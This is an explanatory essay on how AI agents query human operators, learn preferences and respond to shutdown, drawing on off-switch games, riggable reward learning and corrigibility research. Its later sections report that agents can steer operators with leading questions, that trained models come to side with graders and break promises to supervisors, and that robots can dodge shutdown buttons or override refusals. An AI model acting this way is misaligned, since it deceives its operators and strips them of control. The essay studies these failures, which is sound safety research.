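For an agent that cares about roughly the next T steps, the number of delegations grows as T^{1/4} and the regret as T^{3/4}. With a million steps, that is about 32 delegations and a regret of about 3% of the maximum reward. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so a safe but mediocre advisor is enough for the agent to learn excellent behaviour. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the agent learns only to match the mentor.

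However, these figures leave out the number of hypotheses, N. Kosoy's bounds for any particular environment also contain a factor of N^{1.5}, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The regret bound then gives no useful guarantee until T exceeds about 10¹². The theorem also requires a finite number of states, whereas an agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Because this agent avoids anything new, it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of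 the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that the agent respects precedent. For any event E that has not happened before, within a broad limit on how hard E is to recognise, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

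$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world.

Suppose E is the deletion of the operator's only backup. Nobody has to tell the agent that backups matter, because its hypotheses include a world that behaves exactly like the true one until the backup is deleted and then never gives reward again. While the backup exists, no observation can distinguish this world from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering this world, and every plan that deletes the backup has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds another plan or asks the mentor.

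This can require enormous pessimism. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% means the agent may ignore only a hundred-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would greatly increase the probability it assigns to the true world. A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

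Both Bayesian methods have the problem of missing hypotheses unless their prior gives the truth some probability. Kosoy's short list is computable but will probably leave the truth out. Cohen and Hutter's list of all computable worlds is likely to contain it, but no one can carry out the calculation. They also give no limit on how long the questions take to become rare. Plaut and colleagues use distances to avoid computing with a prior, but their agent must still know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

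*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitator, of the kind that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, to restrain a reward-maximising system, which incurs a penalty for departing from what the imitator would do. An ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only what the system knows the person would never do, whereas a pessimistic one rules out anything the person *might* never do. The bound on cubed probabilities from the last section would allow the imitator's probability of asking a question at step t to fall as slowly as t^{−0.4}. At that rate, it would ask about 6,600 questions in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

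### If nobody is there to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor that can either act or abstain. Abstaining gives zero reward and no information. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent knows one situation where acting gives a positive reward, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

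The agent can then learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Acting at a distance r from the familiar situation always loses less than Lr, so nearby experiments can do only a little harm. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, whose size depends on how long the task is, and stops acting wherever the results so far show that it does harm. If inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, though slowly when there are many features. An algorithm that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough.

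Caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1, the task has 1,000 steps, and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose 999 at the first attempt, so an agent that tries even once risks that loss, while one that never tries may miss out on 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in such a setting.

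### Which side effects are allowed?

An agent needs far fewer questions if it knows how the world works and is uncertain only about what the operator minds. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch across an office. It knows that it may move around and flip the switch, but not what else it may change. The boxes in its way may contain something fragile. It has four plans, from fastest to slowest:

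| Plan | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Dirties the carpet |
| Go through the boxes, moving box 1 | Moves box 1, opens door 2 |
| Go through the boxes, moving box 2 | Moves box 2, opens door 2 |
| Walk around the boxes | Opens door 2 |

The robot treats every change as forbidden until the operator allows it. To find out which questions could matter, it first plans as if everything were allowed. This plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of possible questions. The robot then plans with the carpet forbidden, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. Forbidding box 1 as well adds box 2, and forbidding both boxes leads to a route around them. No plan involves the third box or the third door, so the robot need not ask about them. The four objects on the list can be forbidden in 16 combinations, but the method can skip 11 because an earlier plan covers them.

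If the robot asks about the carpet and door 2 and is allowed only the door, it has a safe plan, though the slowest one. Asking about the boxes could then save time, but asking about them first would be useless on its own, because moving a box doesn't help if the door has to stay shut.

When the robot can ask only once, about k objects, Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest worst-case regret relative to any other question of that size. In an example from their slides with three carpets, the penalty is 0 for crossing carpets 1 and 2, 1 for crossing carpet 1 and going around carpet 2, 10 for crossing carpet 3, and 20 for avoiding all three. A greedy robot that can ask about two carpets picks 1 and 2, which are on the best route. If carpet 1 turns out to be forbidden and carpet 3 would have been allowed, the robot incurs a penalty of 20 instead of 10. If it asks about carpets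 1 and 3, its penalty is never more than 1 higher than it would have been with a different question.

They tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. The greedy method was often as good when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. In their reported comparisons by number of relevant carpets, the gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten.

That method requires a safe plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a version of the office where the robot has none. The robot has a probability for each answer, and it asks about one object at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

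Suppose the operator has already ruled out the carpet and the robot can't walk around the boxes. It must then open door 2 and move one of the two boxes. Zhang and colleagues work through a problem with this structure, in which the shared requirement, here the door, has a 50% chance of being allowed and each alternative, here a box, has a 60% chance. It seems natural to start with the likeliest part of a promising plan, which is a box. That takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes

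$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

because a refusal shows at once that no safe plan exists.

Finding the best order becomes slow as the number of objects grows. In grids with 14 carpets, calculating the best question took about 41 seconds each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each question by the progress it would make towards either conclusion. A yes about the door would remove one of two obstacles, leaving only the possibility that both boxes might be forbidden. A no would rule out both remaining plans. The door therefore scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each box scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. Choosing questions by this score, or by a slightly more elaborate one, took almost as few questions as the best order and much less computation.

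Unlike the mentor's pupil, this robot never needs more questions than there are relevant objects (four in the first office). But it learns nothing about box 2 from an answer about box 1, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the permissions are independent. An operator who says "leave the boxes alone" would settle both. The robot also needs a complete list of the things it might change. If the list leaves out noise, the robot may drag an allowed box past a sleeping baby without asking.

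## What if the operator errs, or the system shapes the answers?

The office robot treats every permission as correct and final, but real answers can mislead a system. An operator who knows what they want may still press the wrong button. Another may form a view only while answering, and hold a different one ten questions later. The system may also influence the answer, for example by describing one hotel as the one most organisers choose.

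Repeating a question helps only with random errors. If the operator answers correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is correct 94% of the time. If the operator's view changes between repetitions, the majority mixes old answers with new ones. Repeating a leading question doesn't remove the bias, because the wording pushes every answer in the same direction.

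### Slips and shifting priorities

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied choices such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Active learning usually assumes that preferences are stable, that the hypothesis class can represent them, and that answers contain little noise, but moral judgements may violate all three assumptions. In a related study by some of the same researchers, people judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. On some repeated pairs, they departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, and they were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. Many also weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next.

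To see how this affects active learning, Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose utility was a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features. The system asked each one up to 50 comparison questions and then predicted their answers to 1,000 more. It chose the questions by information gain, by a form of uncertainty sampling, or at random.

One version added random noise to the difference between the two utilities and kept the simulated person's weights constant. Information gain still beat random selection, even with a lot of noise, but uncertainty sampling lost its lead. In the other version, the weights varied from question to question, and neither active rule beat random selection at almost every noise level.

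A likely reason is that easy questions help only against the first kind of noise. Suppose an operator compares hotels by their stars and gives each star a weight of 0.5. If a random error with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the comparison, the operator picks the better hotel 69% of the time when the hotels differ by one star, and 98% of the time when they differ by four. If instead the weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the operator picks the better hotel 84% of the time whatever the gap, because a larger gap magnifies the variation as much as the preference.

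### Changing one's mind partway

In another set of simulations, people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some began to consider only one feature, as people do to save effort. Some went from considering one feature to considering them all, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, information gain recovered well. When people narrowed their attention to their most important feature after ten comparisons, information gain overtook random selection within about ten more. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules often did no better than random selection for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse.

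Active rules are vulnerable when the operator's views change, because they base each new question on earlier answers, including those that no longer hold. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving them less weight. This requires some idea of when views settle, and it sacrifices much of the data when questions are scarce. Discarding ten answers removes a fifth of the data if the limit is 50 questions, but two thirds if it is 15.

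The active rules also lost most of their advantage when people followed if–then rules that a weighted sum cannot express, or cared about many features the system could not observe. These tests used only simulated people, so they do not show how often real operators change their minds this drastically.

An operator may also form a preference while answering the questions, which creates a problem that better statistics cannot solve. Suppose an operator favours parallel sessions if the agent first asks about attendance, but a single room if it first asks about discussion. The operator may have had no view beforehand, in which case neither answer is a misreport and the agent's choice of order helps determine what U is.

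### Choosing whom to ask

One remedy for slips is to ask someone more reliable, usually at a higher price. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a "hidden utility bandit". At each step, the system either acts or pays a teacher to compare two items. When it acts, it obtains a random item, with probabilities that depend on the action, and receives the item's utility without seeing the number. The teachers share the same U, but each has their own price and their own β, the reliability coefficient in the Bradley–Terry formula. The system decides when and whom to ask by simulating many possible sequences of actions and answers.

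An operator who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does. An infallible operator's answers reveal only which of two items is better. A fallible operator errs more often when the items are close in value, so the error rate also reveals how much better one is. The system may need to know this to choose between a safe option and a gamble.

How often teachers make mistakes also helps to estimate their skill. If one teacher picks the better item of a pair 73% of the time and another picks it from the same pair 95% of the time, the logarithms of their odds are about 1 and 3. We can therefore infer that the second teacher's β is about three times the first's without knowing the utilities.

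Each day in the first test, the system either recommended one of three conferences to a student or asked one of three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. Over 20 versions of the task, it earned more than systems that asked for a fixed period and then stopped, and it learned the papers' relevance more accurately. If it could choose when to ask but not whom, it typically failed to identify the best conference. Its advantage over the fixed-period systems is less impressive because they relied on the middle professor, whose β of 0.01 means picking the better of two items that differ by 10 units only 52.5% of the time.

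The second test was a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, with medical tests as the teachers. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62. The system identified the best vaccine while running few tests, but a baseline that chose treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues count this as a failure of the baseline, since the trial was meant to find the best vaccine. However, the reward covered only the patients' health and the price of testing during the trial. If knowing the best vaccine is useful afterwards, the designers should have included the value of that knowledge in U.

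Because the teachers share one U, the model treats every disagreement as an error. Freedman and colleagues note that the people who label data for language models, and the researchers who check them, disagree 23–37% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect different values, which the model leaves out. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates of skill could lead a system to consult some groups of people too rarely.

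### The easier delivery

A more reliable teacher does not help if the system benefits from getting a particular answer. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that must deliver something to a person's home or office. Going to the office takes more energy, which lowers the robot's score. If the person's saying "home" when asked makes home delivery the robot's goal, the robot will force the person to say "home" if it can.

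Suppose delivery to the right place is worth 10, and the trip subtracts 1 for the home and 4 for the office. The operator is equally likely to want either. A neutral question gets an honest answer, but a leading question, such as "Home as usual?", gets "home" from everyone who wants home delivery and from 80% of those who want the office, so 90% of all answers are "home".

| How the robot asks | Average score if the answer defines the goal | Average true utility |
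|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Leading question | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Forces the answer "home" | 9 | 4 |

The first column of numbers is the operator's reported U, and the second is U itself. With a neutral question and an honest operator they are equal, so nobody could tell which one the robot maximises. When the robot can choose the wording, a robot that maximises reported U would give up to 1.2 units to ask the leading question instead of the neutral one, while a robot that maximises U would give up to 2.8 units to avoid the leading question.

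### Belief before and after the answer

A system that treats answers as evidence should satisfy the following condition for every question q and every candidate utility function u:

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\, P(u \mid a, q) = P(u)$$

The left side is the average belief in u after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, and it has to equal the belief before the question. A single answer can still change the belief, but the system cannot choose a question that it expects to raise or lower it. In reply to Armstrong, Christiano calls a learning process unbiased if it meets this condition for every sequence of actions.

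The leading question breaks the condition if the robot takes answers at face value. The robot starts with a 50% belief that the operator wants home delivery. After "home" its belief is 100%, and after "office" it is 0%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

so the robot can expect to raise its belief from 50% to 90% just by choosing its words.

Now suppose the robot knows how the wording affects the operator. Of the 90% who say "home", only 50 percentage points come from people who want home delivery. The robot's belief after hearing "home" is therefore 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the average is

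$$0.9 \times 0.56 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.5$$

This robot correctly estimates that the leading question would yield 4.7 and the neutral one 7.5, so it asks the neutral question.

The repair works only if the robot knows the 80% figure. A robot that believes both wordings are neutral has no reason to prefer or avoid the leading one, and if it uses the leading one, it will deliver to the wrong place 40% of the time.

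### Two parents with different answers

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues develop a general theory of such cases. They call a learning process riggable if the system's choice of policy can change the average reward function it ends up with. A process is uninfluenceable, which is stricter than not being riggable, if the world has already fixed the probability of each reward function and the system's questions only help it find out what kind of world it is in.

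Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first answer decides the career, and the reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker but only 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents' answers differ, the choice of parent still determines the career.

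Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot on this problem in a small grid, where every move took 0.1 off its score. They defined the mother's answer as correct. The last column gives the score of a robot whose goal was set by what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her.

| What the robot knows | What it learns to do | Score by its own process | True score | Score with the corrected goal |
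|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the robot walks over to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when the answer is spoken. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer it can predict. Until it asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, and half the credit for the money exceeds the full reward for becoming a doctor.

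A riggable process can lead the robot to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 unit whichever career is right. A robot that knows the parents' answers still asks her, because a score of 9 for banker is higher than 1 for doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a loss.

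But being unriggable is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded for losing. Its goal still has a 50% chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

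The independence of the parents' answers is also fragile. A robot that overhears the mother recommending medicine now has a reason to ask the father. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* notes that an equivalent uninfluenceable process would remain stable if the robot received extra information.

The corrected goal in the table uses a general repair that defines the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the note. But the agent then has to work out what would have happened in a world it cannot observe, and the designers have to define the default policy beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning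 process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Does Bayes' rule remove the incentive?

Armstrong's 2016 post was aimed at cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a human knows the reward function and a system tries to maximise it without knowing it. Christiano replied that in the usual version, the human's values are fixed before the system acts and the human's words are only evidence about them, so influencing the words does not change the values. He could not construct any Bayesian agent, even one with a wrong model of the human, that would manipulate a human in the way Armstrong described.

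Jessica Taylor supported this with an example. An AI believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The AI also believes that the person will report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have received the drug. Giving them heroin then has an expected value of

$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 5 = -1$$

The AI assigns probability 0.44 to hearing "I like it" in either case, so the drug would not improve its information. But someone who has just had heroin may well ask for more. The AI's model is badly wrong here, but because the AI does not foresee the request, it has no incentive to cause it.

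According to Taylor, the manipulation that Armstrong feared requires two inconsistent models, one that correctly predicts what the person will say and another that misinterprets it. The robot with the leading question fits this description because it predicts that 90% of people will say "home" and then treats each answer as honest. Christiano and Taylor considered this a strange design that nobody had proposed. But *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the 2020 paper, warns that even a process that looks like updating a prior on evidence can allow manipulation. The delivery robot is an example, because it starts at even odds and revises them after each answer, but not by Bayes' rule.

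Armstrong replied to Taylor that a mistaken model of the human can cause the same harm without any change in values. Suppose the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational. It predicts that someone forced to take heroin will ask for more, and concludes that this person has always valued heroin conditional on being forced to take it. The AI treats that preference as fixed from the start and can satisfy it by forcing the drug on them.

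Christiano seems right that the system gains nothing by steering its own beliefs if values are fixed and the same model both predicts and interprets the answers. But the interpretation could still be wrong. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later made a similar argument, and *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that the difficulty remains until someone works out what human preferences are. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* goes further and claims that almost the whole problem lies in the update rule, since observations reveal preferences only when combined with assumptions about how people choose.

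### Siding with the grader

Training may produce a system that pursues the reported U even if nobody designs one. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and a model can earn high scores either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these a model does, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training.

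The two goals lead to the same behaviour unless the grader and the developers want different things, so the researchers had to create a conflict. Stating one in the prompt is unreliable, since a model may recognise the test. Instead, they trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. The measure was

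$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f, \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f, \text{grader doesn't})$$

where rate_f is how often the copy's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs the two parties to have opposed preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents stating that EU law favoured a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. When the preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

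Across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions sided more with the grader, against both users and developers, as training went on, though this trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test, which tested honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. The model then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, or the reverse.

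| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gaps are more informative than the individual rates because, on the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably by drawing attention to honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

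The grader in the documents was an automated program whose verdicts the model could not influence, so the study does not show that a model would ask leading questions. It does suggest that training can shift a model's loyalty from the people it serves to whatever scores it, which would be the operator's reported U if the operator's ratings provide the score. The operator would also find this shift hard to notice, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned the reward.

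## Will the system still want to ask once it is nearly sure?

Suppose training produces a system that pursues U itself rather than the operator's ratings and applies Bayes' rule correctly. It still needs a reason to seek the operator's answers. The hope is that it will have one without any special rule, because the operator knows something about U that the system doesn't.

### The off switch as a question

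*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the source of the model that Armstrong criticised, formalises this hope as a game. The human and the robot receive the same payoff, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot learns about θ by watching the human. Later papers call such games assistance games.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small game of this kind to study shutdown. The robot has an act in mind that is worth U to the human, and it moves first:

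| Robot's move | Payoff if the human presses the switch | Payoff if the human doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the act and wait | 0 | U |
| Bypass the human and act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore gains

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U],\, 0) \;\ge\; 0$$

over the robot's best alternative, which is the value of information of a single permission query. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks that U might be above or below zero.

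*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob still prefers to ask, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

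All of this depends on the human pressing the switch for good reasons. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whether its plan was good or bad, the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a human who errs mainly on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

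$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the act go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. With μ = 1 and β = 1, Δ is about 0.6 when σ is 3 and about −0.1 when σ is 1, so the more certain robot acts without waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation beyond normal distributions and this pattern of errors.

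### From 0.9 to 0.999

The conference agent's incentive to ask about deleting an old folder fades quickly as the agent becomes more certain. With the same payoffs as before, the agent prefers deleting the folder to leaving it alone once its belief p exceeds 5/6, and an error-free answer is then worth 50(1 − p).

| Belief that deletion is acceptable | Value of asking | Operator's error rate above which obeying the answer is worse than deleting | Belief after a refusal, if 1% of answers are wrong |
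|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 36% | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.91 |

If a question lowers utility by 0.1 and a wrong deletion lowers it by 50, the agent stops asking once its belief that a folder can be deleted exceeds 0.998. If its belief is 0.999 and that probability is accurate, the operator should want it not to ask. Asking about 1,000 such folders would lose 100 and prevent, on average, one loss of 50. But if one folder in ten is precious, deleting them all without asking loses 5,000. The agent behaves the same way in both cases because its calculation uses its own probability, not the actual share of precious folders.

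The third column treats the answer as binding. Neth finds the same effect in the hotel example, where a Rob who is 90% sure does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading. A system that can decide for itself after hearing the answer has no reason to avoid a free one, but Neth points out that it may then ignore the answer, as happens in the last column. An agent at 0.999 that hears "no" lowers its belief to 0.91, which is still above 5/6, so if it has to decide immediately, it deletes the folder the operator has just told it to keep. Asking "are you sure?" would be well worth 0.1 at that point, provided the operator's second answer doesn't repeat the error in the first.

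Neth also doubts that a real system would always want free information. The theorem used to support the view that it would assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system should give some probability to updating incorrectly. In some situations, it would then do better to refuse the evidence. Designers might also try to make a system cautious by giving extra weight to the worst case, but such a system can prefer not to ask because the answer might mislead it.

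Even a perfectly rational operator may not be enough to make the agent want to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows, and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder that it has checked is a duplicate, but the operator sees only the name "Accounts" and would sensibly refuse. Deleting the folder without asking is then better for both of them. Explaining that it is a duplicate would be better still, if the operator has time to listen and reason to believe the agent.

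### Once there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. MIRI developed the point into an objection known as fully updated deference, and aimed it at the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. It goes roughly as follows:

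1. The system maximises expected U, given a prior over candidate utility functions and a rule for updating on evidence.
2. It can gather evidence about U by observing people, whether or not they can switch it off.
3. Eventually it expects no further observation to change its plans. If some doubt remains, the system can only maximise the average of the remaining candidates, and that average is a fixed function.
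4. If the prior or the updating rule is wrong, this fixed function may be far from what the operator values.
5. By the system's own calculation, an operator who tries to correct it at that stage would lower expected utility. The system therefore has no reason to accept the correction and some reason to prevent it.

The problem can start long before the system finishes learning. Suppose the system considers three candidate utility functions equally likely. Optimising the right one yields 10, optimising a wrong one yields 0, and an operator who switches the system off and continues alone achieves 6. Acting on a guess yields about 3.3 on average, so the system prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it can evade the switch, watch the operator until it knows which candidate is right, and only then act, it expects 10. If the operator's actual utility function U is none of the three, that expectation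 is wrong, and the system cannot tell this from its own beliefs.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has no doubt about making paperclips, but it is unsure of the colour and would presumably welcome advice on it.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a milder example, in which the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible acts. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this act is bad, but the second might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the second act. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves the problem, because a human who could have said "wait" but says "shut down" must think that neither act is worth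 doing. The post describes it as somewhat reassuring that its disobedient robots mostly pause instead of doing what the human has just refused. The agent at 0.999 is less reassuring because it goes ahead with the deletion.

Defenders of assistance games tend to accept the first three premises but deny that they describe a problem. If the prior includes the truth and the updating rule is right, a system that has learned all it can knows U about as well as anyone could, and it should overrule a mistaken operator when U favors doing so. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about U matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the objection very compelling. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the related point that human irrationality does little harm if the system knows exactly how people err.

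This defence seems right, but it depends entirely on premise 4. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function. Neth remarks that the right prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down, and once answers can be misleading, the prior determines whether the system lets people switch it off.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small mistake can make a robot ignore human advice. A robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky act is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky act whatever the human recommends, because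 both values are greater than 1. One game in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50, which brings the average payoff below zero even if the human plays perfectly.

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and may learn about it from the human in the approved way, but it has no uncertainty about the sign.

Adding a shutdown button on the way to the risky act changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores the order to stop. Carey then hard-codes obedience to that order. The human can now ask for the safe act and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, an average of 0.9. But if some route avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid the button, but then working robots shut down too and achieve nothing. Carey also tries a reward equal to whatever the robot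 would have earned by continuing from the button. This works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

A trial period can also miss such errors. Suppose the robot follows the human's suggestions for a while, then acts alone only if it has predicted them accurately. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good act from a bad one and records both as "a". The human chooses the good act every time, the robot predicts "a" with perfect accuracy, and after the trial it does the bad act forever.

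Carey designed these games to produce failures, so they don't indicate how common such errors would be. But they do undercut the use of the off-switch theorem as a safeguard. People want a shutdown button in case some other part of the system goes wrong, but the theorem covers only systems whose prior and reward model are right.

### Wider doubts

The obvious fix is a broader prior, but Carey objects that the system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Capping the agent's confidence would be simpler. If the conference agent can never be more than 99% sure that a deletion is acceptable, an error-free answer is always worth at least 0.5, so the agent always asks. Even if 1% of answers are wrong, a refusal lowers its confidence to 50% or less, so it also obeys.

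The cap rescues an agent that is confidently wrong about folders. If the agent was right, however, the questions the cap causes lose 100 for every loss of 50 that it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations. Their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and additional uncertainty did more damage the more options the robot had. The cap does not help with the sign error, because Carey's faulty robot would still prefer the risky act even if it were permanently unsure about θ. The cap also does not add considerations that are missing from the hypothesis class.

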